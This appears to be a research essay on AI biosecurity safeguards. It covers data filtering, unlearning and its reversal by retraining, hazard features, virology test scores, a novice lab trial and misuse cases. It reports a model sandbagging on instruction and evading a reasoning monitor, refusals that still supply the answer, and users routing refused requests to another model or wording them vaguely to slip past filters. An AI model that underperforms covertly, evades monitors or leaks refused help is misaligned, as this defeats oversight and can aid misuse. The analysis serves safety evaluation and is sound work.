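The fill-in scores suggest that the filtered models learned almost none of the tested material. They still did better than guessing on the robust questions, which could mean that some knowledge remained or that those questions contain other shortcuts. One experiment gives some support to the second explanation. The team trained models on deliberately false biology documents, expecting this to make them even less capable, but it often raised their scores. False documents shouldn't teach correct facts, so the models may instead have learned patterns that help with questions of this type.

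The researchers also checked whether the filtered models scored lower only because they had less practice with multiple-choice questions. They trained one filtered and one unfiltered model on nearly 99,000 multiple-choice documents, screened with the term list. Both improved by about two points on the robust questions, and the gap stayed at about ten points. Weak elicitation is therefore unlikely to explain the gap.

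None of this shows how filtering would affect a leading model. The researchers trained only until the unfiltered model passed 50% on WMDP-Bio, and its fill-in score was just 11 points above chance, so the filters had little knowledge to remove.

### Revealing knowledge and teaching it again

The team then trained the models on scientific papers about the removed subject, for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models resisted this far longer than unfiltered models with safeguards added after training. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred steps.

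The resistance is modest in absolute terms. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filter this way would cost less than $100 in computing. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues agree that anyone able to run a short training session could probably run a longer one, and suggest that the real obstacle may be collecting suitable text.

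Training a model on papers about the removed subject can't show whether it already had the knowledge, because it could learn the missing facts from the papers. Training on unrelated text is a clearer test. When the researchers trained the models on ordinary Wikipedia articles, the filtered models' scores on the hazardous subject did not rise, but an unfiltered model with a safeguard called circuit breaking soon regained its knowledge of the subject. The articles didn't cover it, so most of that knowledge must already have been in the model.

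A model can also use information in its prompt that it didn't learn in training. The team made 1,000 questions from the abstracts of biology papers and asked them with and without the abstract. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt. This matters for models that can search the web, although a person with the same search tool could find the text directly. Adding circuit breaking stopped the filtered models from using the abstracts, but no combination of safeguards withstood both further training and access to the text.

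Filtering also seems to work better for some problems than others. In a separate experiment, the team tested smaller models that other researchers had trained without toxic and harmful text. These models were only slightly harder to retrain into complying with harmful requests, and they complied more readily when the prompt contained examples of compliance. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues suggest that filtering can remove precise facts but not a general tendency, such as trying to do whatever the user asks. The developers of the smaller models had proposed that a model sometimes needs to understand harm to resist it. If so, a model trained without text about a hazard may also be worse at recognising it, and its inability to help would have to make up for weaker refusals.

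### Filtering in protein models

Protein language models are trained on sequences of amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, instead of ordinary text. Maiwald and colleagues trained such models in five sizes, from 8 million to 3 billion parameters, using the design of the existing ESM-2 family. They removed different sets of viral proteins from the training data. The broadest filter removed all viral proteins and their close relatives, about 4.8% of the entries.

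In one of their tests, a model predicts how mutations affect a protein. The score is a rank correlation, which is 1 if the model puts the mutations in the right order and about 0 if its predictions are unrelated to the measurements. For viral proteins, filtering lowered the correlation by 0.068 in the 650-million-parameter model and by 0.124 in the largest one. Performance on non-viral proteins hardly changed.

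The effect of filtering grew with model size because the unfiltered models gained more from being larger. Between the smallest and largest sizes, the unfiltered model's correlation on viral proteins rose by 0.196, compared with 0.071 for a model trained without viral proteins. Maiwald and colleagues report that two other studies from 2026, by Rathi and Radford and by Roland and colleagues, found the same trend in models of ordinary text. If the trend continues, filtering would remove more capability from leading models than these small experiments suggest.

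The average fall on viral proteins is a poor guide to the effect on any particular pathogen, because the loss varied widely between viruses. In the largest model, retroviruses accounted for most of the loss and were the only family for which the researchers were confident that mutation predictions had got worse. For the family that includes influenza, the correlation fell by just 0.018.

Further training on the removed proteins restored nearly all the lost performance and cost less than $80 in computing, even for the largest model. As with the text models, this training supplied missing knowledge, so the recovery doesn't show that the filtered model already had it. The data are also easier to get, since most relevant protein sequences are public.

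Some abilities can return without the removed data. When the researchers trained the largest filtered model on measurements of mutations in non-viral proteins only, its correlation on viral proteins rose from 0.141 to 0.214, closing 63% of its original gap to the unfiltered model. *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* (2025) reports a related result for Evo 2, a DNA model whose training data excluded viruses that infect animals, plants and other complex organisms. Simple probes on its activations predicted virulence and the effects of mutations about as well as probes on a model trained without such filtering. So a developer can't assume that a model lacks an ability because its training data left out the obvious examples.

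### Knowledge that stays in the weights

Most developers would rather change a finished model than train a new one. "Unlearning" methods try to make an existing model lose selected knowledge. Li and colleagues developed one along with their benchmark. Early versions of their paper call it CUT, but it is better known as RMU. It adjusts the model so that hazardous text produces different activations, while other text produces nearly the same activations as before. The early version minimises

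‖new − (original + c·u)‖² on hazardous text + α‖new − original‖² on other text

where "new" and "original" are the activations at one layer after and before the change. The direction u is the difference between the model's activations for "You are a novice" at a subject and for "You are an expert" at it. The number c sets the size of the push, and α sets how strongly the method protects everything else. The version that later studies use pushes the activations towards a random direction.

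The early version of the method reduced Zephyr 7B's accuracy on WMDP-Bio from 65.5% to 29.3%, while its accuracy on MMLU fell only from 58.5% to 57.0%. When the researchers trained probes to read the answers from the model's activations, the probes did only slightly better than chance. They concluded that the method does more than superficially hide the knowledge.

Their own description gives a reason to doubt this. The method changes the weights of only three layers, so facts stored in the other layers should still be there. Scrambled activations could stop the model from using those facts and a probe from reading them. Circuit breaking has a similar effect. It adds small adjustments at several layers so that the activations for harmful text are at right angles to the original ones.

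Deeb and Roger designed a test to distinguish hidden knowledge from lost knowledge. They took facts that a model should have unlearned and split them into two groups, such that knowing one group doesn't help anyone guess the other. They retrained the model on the first group and tested it on the second. If the second group had really gone, the retraining shouldn't bring it back. They reported a recovery rate:

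recovery rate = accuracy of the unlearned model after retraining / accuracy of the original model after the same retraining

For facts from pretraining, the recovery rate was above 88% for every method they tried, including RMU, as long as the method hadn't badly damaged the model's other abilities. Guessing inflates this rate. If the original model scores 60%, a model that has lost all the knowledge still scores 25% by guessing, which is a recovery rate of 42%. Even so, 88% means that most of the knowledge survived. Retraining also recovered most of the lost accuracy in the unlearned Zephyr model that Li and colleagues released. This is strong evidence that a probe can find almost nothing in a model that still has the knowledge.

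Newer research gives more mixed results. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) ran the same kind of test on Llama 3.1 8B, which scored 65.1% on MMLU before unlearning.

| Method and subject | Accuracy before | After unlearning | After retraining on other questions | MMLU after unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU, biosecurity | 64.0% | 26.7% | 49.8% | 45.5% |
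| RMU, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 28.7% | 54.6% | 52.8% |
| Best new method, cybersecurity | 57.6% | 25.9% | 31.6% | 64.7% |

Retraining restored about 62% of the accuracy that RMU had removed in biosecurity and about 90% in cybersecurity. It restored about 18% in cybersecurity after the best new method, which left the model's general abilities intact.

Xiao and colleagues explain the difference by how much activations vary along each direction. A few directions account for most of the variation, and ordinary unlearning mainly changes those. Their analysis suggests that retraining reverses the change along a direction at a rate that depends on its variance, σ²:

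share reversed ≈ 1 − exp(−k σ² t)

Here t is the amount of retraining and k is a constant. Retraining that reverses 95% of the change along one direction reverses only about 26% along a direction with a tenth of the variance. The new method therefore concentrates its changes in the low-variance directions. This makes the knowledge harder to recover, but it doesn't establish that the knowledge is gone. More retraining, or a different way of bringing it out, might still recover it.

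Other tests can make unlearning look more effective than it is. Deeb and Roger found that some methods were much better at removing facts that researchers had recently taught a model than facts from pretraining. *BLADE* (2026) tests its method's resistance to retraining on TOFU, a benchmark of made-up facts. Retraining weakened the forgetting even there, but the retraining data contained the forgotten facts, so the test can't distinguish recovering them from learning them again. *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) still measures forgetting by accuracy on WMDP, which can't distinguish hidden knowledge from lost knowledge either.

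*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, cites research in which training on a handful of unrelated examples restored most of the hazardous abilities of a model treated with RMU. The researchers concluded that unlearning, like refusal training, mostly obscures knowledge. The survey also reports that words from the unlearned material can spoil the model's answers to harmless questions, a side effect that recalls system B. Someone who tested such a model only with prompts containing those words might greatly underestimate its knowledge.

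### Quiet features and active ones

These results limit what an auditor can infer from hazard features. RMU and circuit breaking deliberately change the activations that hazardous text produces, so a feature found in the original model may become inactive after either treatment because the pattern it responds to is gone. The model's refusals could then look deep in DeLeeuw's terms, since he treats low hazard activity as a good sign. But a little further training might restore both the knowledge and the activity.

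Hazard features can also be active in a model that knows nothing useful. A model could learn from news reports that anthrax is dangerous without reading how to produce it. It could then represent a request about anthrax as harmful and refuse for that reason, as system D does. The filters in *Deep Ignorance* would leave much of this general text in place, because they flagged a document only if it contained two technical terms.

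Nobody seems to have measured hazard features in the filtered models, and O'Brien, Casper and colleagues list the internal workings of ignorance as a subject for future research. They have released most of what such a study would need, including matching models with and without filtering and versions of both with circuit breaking. An auditor could run the same hazardous prompts through all of them. Features that reflect retrieval of the answer should be much less active in the filtered models, while features that reflect the topic or harm recognition might be nearly as active as in the unfiltered one. Suppose circuit breaking suppressed a feature in the unfiltered model, and training on unrelated text then restored both the feature and the correct answers. The auditor would know that the model had still had the knowledge while the feature was inactive.

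## What an active hazard feature says about misuse risk

A hazard feature that is active during a refusal doesn't by itself show that the model is dangerous. DeLeeuw comes close to drawing that conclusion when he writes that a model with an intact internal representation behind its refusal is potentially "one framing shift from compliance". But he also warns that D is "not a safety score" and that his audit doesn't test whether a model can answer hazardous questions. Inferring misuse risk from the feature takes four steps, and each needs a different kind of evidence.

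| Inference | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|
| The feature is active, so the model represents the hazard and not just the topic | Activity on prompts that vary the hazard but keep the topic and vocabulary the same |
| The model represents the hazard, so it holds correct and usable knowledge | Expert-graded answers from a version that doesn't refuse |
| The model holds the knowledge, so a user could obtain it | Attempts to get it from the product itself, with its filters and account checks |
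| A user could obtain it, so someone's chance of causing harm rises | Trials that compare people with and without the model, and information about who is trying |

DeLeeuw hasn't established that his features represent hazard. Even if they did, they would be weak evidence of knowledge, because a model like system D can recognise a danger without having any useful information about it.

How far an active feature should change an auditor's mind depends on how often it would be active in a model that lacks the knowledge. Suppose the auditor starts out thinking that a model is equally likely to have the knowledge or to lack it. Suppose also that the feature is active in 95% of models with the knowledge and 85% of models without it, because both kinds recognise the subject as dangerous. Then

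P(knowledge, given an active feature) = 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.85) ≈ 0.53

The reading raises the auditor's estimate from 50% to 53%. These figures are invented, but auditors could measure real ones in the filtered and unfiltered models from *Deep Ignorance*.

### What the newest models know about virology

Asking a model questions is a more direct way to find out what it knows. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions about practical laboratory work with viruses, particularly troubleshooting failed experiments. It covers methods with both legitimate and harmful uses but leaves out openly hazardous material. Each question describes a laboratory situation, sometimes with an image, and lists four to ten statements. A model gets credit only if it selects every true statement and no false one. Four statements allow 16 selections and ten allow 1,024, so guessing rarely succeeds.

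| Who took the test | Score | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| 36 virologists, on average | 22.1% | SecureBio |
| GPT-5.5, before release | 52.0% | SecureBio |
| GPT-6 Astra | 55.8% | OpenAI |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.4% | Anthropic |

GPT-5.5 outscored every expert who took the test. Different testers evaluated each of the three models, so the gaps of a few points between the models' scores may not mean much.

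Refusals complicate the score for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. In OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company also gives a score of 63.1%, which counts every refused question as correct. The difference implies that Astra refused about 7.3% of the questions. Leaving those questions out gives a third figure:

0.558 / (1 − 0.073) ≈ 60%

OpenAI treats the 63.1% as a cautious upper bound for this test, because Astra refused some questions and OpenAI doesn't know how it would have answered them. OpenAI also warns that better prompting or further training could bring out abilities that its evaluations missed.

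A high score on one test doesn't guarantee a high score on a similar one. Astra scored 41.4% when OpenAI asked it to find errors in published laboratory protocols, or 45.4% with refusals counted as correct. The comparable score for a strong human expert was 54%. The *Beam Model Technical Report* describes the virology test as measuring knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from start to finish.

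Companies use such results to decide which safeguards a model needs. OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give novices meaningful help with known severe threats. It rates a model "Critical" if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or could complete the whole engineering process without a person. Astra scored above OpenAI's threshold on three of the four tests for High and on none of the four current tests for Critical. OpenAI therefore treats Astra as High, but describes the rating as precautionary and says laboratory studies might overturn it.

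Anthropic similarly distinguishes CB-1, which concerns known chemical and biological weapons, from CB-2, which concerns new ones. In July 2026 Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5 as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities, and gave it the same protections as the earlier Opus 4.8. Anthropic judged that Claude Sonnet 5 would give limited help to people who couldn't otherwise develop such weapons. It was less sure how much the model might speed up the work of people who already had the expertise.

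### Refusals that contain part of the answer

A model may hold dangerous knowledge that its users can't access. SecureBio's test of GPT-5.5 gives some idea of how well the model's own refusals keep such knowledge from users, because OpenAI had switched off the biology filter for the test.

The model sometimes gave the help it had just refused to give. One set of tasks required specialised software for protein design with possible harmful uses. On one of these tasks, every attempt contained a refusal, yet the model still earned points for correct work. Typically it declined the request, offered a safer alternative, and then made suggestions that also met the original aim. In *ABC-Bench*, it fully or partly refused 23% of attempts at one task, but usually still submitted a partly correct answer.

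SecureBio's specialists also held about 22 hours of open-ended conversations with two early versions of the model. The model usually kept to general concepts and withheld practical detail, but presenting a request as benign sometimes weakened its refusals. SecureBio concludes that this behaviour probably limits the help available to novices, while experienced scientists might still benefit from high-level direction. The specialists didn't try hard to defeat the refusals, so the conversations don't show what a determined user could get.

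If a response starts with a refusal and then supplies the answer, the label "refuse" is wrong. Reading the rest of the response would reveal this more reliably than checking for an active hazard feature, though the feature might still be useful because features that reflect retrieval of the answer could be active.

How a user reaches the model also affects what they can obtain from it. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 that its biology filters hadn't run on contractors' conversations between May 2025 and April 2026. A contractor and a member of the public could therefore send the same request to the same model and face different safeguards, and examining the model's features would not have revealed the difference.

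### A laboratory trial with novices

The best public evidence on whether models help people do laboratory work comes from a randomised trial, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). In the summer of 2025, 153 people with little laboratory experience worked on five tasks for up to 39 four-hour sessions. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence, although the virus in the trial was a harmless one used in gene therapy. The participants had a fully equipped laboratory but no protocols, and their only instruction was safety training and a short course on using language models.

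The researchers randomly assigned 77 people to use the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and 76 people to use only the internet. The models ran without safety filters, so filters can't explain the results.

The main measure was whether a participant completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with access to models did so (5.2%), compared with five people without it (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79 (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 2.62). The trial therefore found no benefit on its main measure, but the result is compatible with models more than doubling the success rate.

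The group with models did better on other measures. In cell culture, 68.8% of the people with models succeeded, compared with 55.3% of those without, and those with models succeeded about six days sooner. The group with models was ahead at 21 of the 22 steps into which Hong and colleagues divided the tasks. Using a statistical model to combine the results, the researchers estimated that access to models made success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison.

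The trial also suggests some reasons why models that do well on biology tests didn't help more. In the DNA task, they often gave participants wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like or how to handle them without contamination. People who used the models more were not clearly more successful at cell culture. A novice may not know what to ask, or may not notice that an answer is wrong.

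### Why the trial doesn't settle the matter for newer models

Even for the models it tested, the trial was too small to rule out a substantial effect. Hong and colleagues had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the model group to complete the core tasks. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

The models have also changed. Participants got access to GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, about two weeks before the trial ended, and most of their work relied on older systems. If wrong DNA sequences held people back, a model that gets them right could help much more, even if it is only slightly better overall. Hong and colleagues point to newer biology systems that make fewer such errors. They also expect people to get better at using models and warn against treating their result as an estimate of "worst-case frontier risk".

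One of Anthropic's trials suggests that newer models give more help, at least by some measures. According to *Section 2*, a web summary of the company's evaluations of Claude Mythos Preview, participants who used that model in a virology trial made an average of 4.3 critical failures, compared with 6.6 for those who used the older Opus 4.6. No laboratory trial of novices with 2026 models seems to have been published, so we don't know whether this improvement would carry over to physical work.

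A better model might not improve people's laboratory results, because it still can't do the hands-on work for them. The mid-2025 models already did well on written biology tests, and higher scores since then don't establish that people will do better in the laboratory. The trial is also weak evidence about trained biologists, who can spot a wrong answer and already have the practical skills that the novices lacked.

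### Access, intent and the safeguards around a model

Uplift matters only if someone who would misuse it has access to the model. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes five cases in which scientists used Claude for biological research that could also contribute to weapons. The company doesn't claim that any of the scientists intended harm, and says the cases are not evidence of an imminent biological threat.

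In May 2026, Anthropic's filter blocked a request for help with a grant application. The proposed research would have made a mosquito-borne virus more transmissible and better at evading the immune system. Anthropic traced the request to a platform that gave scientists covert access to Claude from countries where it isn't available. The platform's developer had built a system that sent requests Claude would refuse to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts, but the operator returned within days.

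The platform in this case was designed to send the question to another model, so it made no difference whether Claude's refusals rested on its own recognition of hazard. An auditor who read Claude's features perfectly would have learned nothing about the model that answered.

In another case, a researcher planning bird flu experiments exchanged thousands of messages with Claude, but Anthropic's filters blocked the work on its stronger models. The researcher had to use two of the weakest models, which Anthropic estimates gave limited, mostly clerical help.

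The filter let through most of the work in the remaining cases because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known weapons. In about an hour, Opus 5 drafted a complete grant application on how poxviruses evade the immune system. The project aimed to weaken a virus, but the same findings could help someone preserve or strengthen it. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins, mostly for stated medical purposes.

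A hazard feature could have been active in all these conversations, and just as active if every project had been purely medical, because it responds to the content of the text, which often doesn't reveal the user's intent. Anthropic concludes that a filter can't both allow beneficial work and prevent harm in such technical areas. It wants to offer its strongest biology capabilities only through programmes that check who users are and where they work.

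Outsiders can't verify much of this. Anthropic selected the cases, withheld the names and estimated the uplift itself. It also has an interest in showing that its safeguards work. But the cases show why the same model can pose different risks depending on who uses it and through which service.

### What a closed model's refusal is worth when open models are available

A closed model's refusal prevents only help that a person couldn't easily get elsewhere. SecureBio estimates that closed models are about four months ahead of open-weight models in capability, and even the most cautious open-weight model it tested refused fewer than half of *BioTIER*'s hazardous prompts. If the same gap applies to hazardous biology, a closed model's refusal may delay access to a given capability by only a few months.

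Someone who runs an open-weight model on their own computer faces no provider filter or account ban, and can retrain the model. This takes equipment and skill, so closed models' refusals may still stop some novices. Those refusals protect least against people with technical expertise, who are also the people Anthropic is least sure about.

An auditor who reports that a closed model's refusals are sound should also report which alternatives to the model are available and how capable they are. If a more capable alternative becomes available, the same refusals could prevent much less misuse, even though the model hasn't changed.

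### From a quiet feature to safety

Suppose that an auditor finds no active hazard features. The reverse argument is just as tempting, and every part of it can fail.

| Inference | How it can fail | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The feature is quiet, so the model doesn't represent the hazard | The autoencoder missed the relevant feature, or the model represented the hazard only while reading the prompt | Probes and other autoencoders, at several layers and points in the text |
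| The model doesn't represent the hazard, so it lacks the knowledge | Unlearning changed the activations but left the facts in the weights | Retraining on text that doesn't contain the facts |
| The model lacks the knowledge, so a user can't get dangerous help from it | The user supplies documents or trains the model on them | Tests with search tools and further training |
| The user can't get dangerous help, so nobody's chance of causing harm rises | Ordinary technical help is enough to make a difference | Trials that measure what people achieve overall |

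With the invented figures used earlier, a quiet feature is better evidence than an active one. It would be quiet in 5% of models with the knowledge and 15% of models without it, so the chance that the model has the knowledge falls from 50% to 25%. But suppose developers have used unlearning on a fifth of the models that have the knowledge, and that this always silences the feature. It would then be quiet in 24% of the models with the knowledge (0.8 × 0.05 + 0.2), and

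P(knowledge, given a quiet feature) = 0.24 / (0.24 + 0.15) ≈ 0.62

Depending on how developers trained a model, an inactive hazard feature can be evidence that the model has hazardous knowledge. An auditor therefore needs to know about that training before interpreting inactivity as a good sign.

In the trial by Hong and colleagues, the clearest sign of a benefit from model help was in cell culture, a routine technique in harmless research. A feature that responds specifically to hazard should not be active while a model explains that technique. If models do increase the risk of misuse, part of the increase may therefore come from ordinary help, in conversations where no hazard feature is active.

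Users can also keep information about the hazard out of the conversation, which leaves a model less to recognise. In one of Anthropic's toxin cases, a researcher told Claude to describe the proteins vaguely in progress reports.

### Where internal readings could help

Some uses of a feature reading don't depend on the whole argument from feature to harm. A company could use a probe or a group of features to choose which conversations to examine more closely. The detector would have to pick out the right conversations, but the company wouldn't need to show what the model knows. Google DeepMind uses activation probes this way for cyberattacks. Anthropic expanded its own "probe detections" to cover more signs of high-risk behaviour after studying 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse.

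The company would need to measure the detector's errors on realistic traffic, because hazardous requests are rare. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is hazardous, and the detector catches 99% of hazardous conversations but wrongly flags 0.1% of the rest. For every 100,000 conversations, it would produce about 100 false alarms and one correct one. That ratio could be acceptable if each alarm leads to a second check, but not if it leads to an automatic ban.

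Human testers could also use the readings to find weak spots. They might look for topics on which a model shows strong harm recognition but often answers anyway, or refuses only when the request is worded in certain ways. A company could check whether this helps by giving two teams the same amount of time, one with the readings and one without, and counting the serious failures each team finds. A wrong hint would waste some time but wouldn't by itself lead anyone to declare the model safe.

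A third use is to compare versions of a model. When a refusal rate jumps, as Gemini's did, an internal comparison could show whether the model has changed or only the filter around it. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.6 includes an internal comparison of models. For biology, a developer would first have to measure how much the readings vary between versions whose handling of hazards hasn't changed. An autoencoder trained on the old version may fit the new one badly, so a feature could stop activating for reasons unrelated to safety.

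Better auditing methods may be needed most for detecting abilities that a model withholds. When OpenAI instructed Astra to do badly on WMDP, its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its written reasoning caught fewer than 11% of the deliberate mistakes, though the same monitor caught nearly all of those made by an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra was following instructions, so the test doesn't show that it would underperform on its own. Still, OpenAI concludes that it probably couldn't reliably catch a model that did, and calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's reasoning.

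Internal features are an obvious candidate for detecting hidden knowledge, since Goel and colleagues found one that still marked the right answers while Claude 3.5 Haiku gave wrong ones. Before using such a feature for biology, evaluators would have to test it on models that are hiding knowledge and on models that lack it. Otherwise, an inactive feature could mean that a model is hiding knowledge or that it has none to hide.

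### What could go into a safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In a risk report's section on known chemical and biological weapons, Anthropic covers how an attack might happen, what its models can do, and which safeguards it uses. The safeguards include filters, later review of conversations, access controls, rewards for people who report weaknesses, and protection of the model's weights. A feature reading could support one part of such an argument but not replace the others.

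For example, a developer who had run the full test of internal backing could write: "On these new prompts, suppressing the model's recognition of hazard reduced refusals from 90% to 30%, while comparable changes elsewhere had little effect." That would be good evidence about why this version refuses these requests. It would also be a reason to expect refusals to hold up when users reword the requests, which testers could check.

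A developer could also report how often a probe misses hazardous requests. If it misses none of 300 independent hazardous requests, its true miss rate on requests of that kind is probably below 1%, because a probe that missed 1% would catch all 300 only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). This estimate wouldn't apply to requests that people deliberately write to be unlike the ones in the test.

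The developer can't conclude from inactive hazard features that the model lacks dangerous knowledge, or from active ones that it gives people uplift. Refusals that rest on the model's own recognition of hazard also don't make it safe to publish the weights, because anyone who has the weights can change the model's internal states, including those that cause it to refuse. The decision to publish should depend on what the model can do once it no longer refuses.

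Regulators could reasonably ask for the validation results behind any internal reading that a company relies on, and for new tests after each update. Setting a maximum value for D would not be sensible. DeLeeuw suggests that a validated measure of refusal depth might one day help decide who gets access to biological AI tools. But two calibrations of his current score rank the risk tiers in opposite orders, so a company could make the same model pass or fail by choosing between them.
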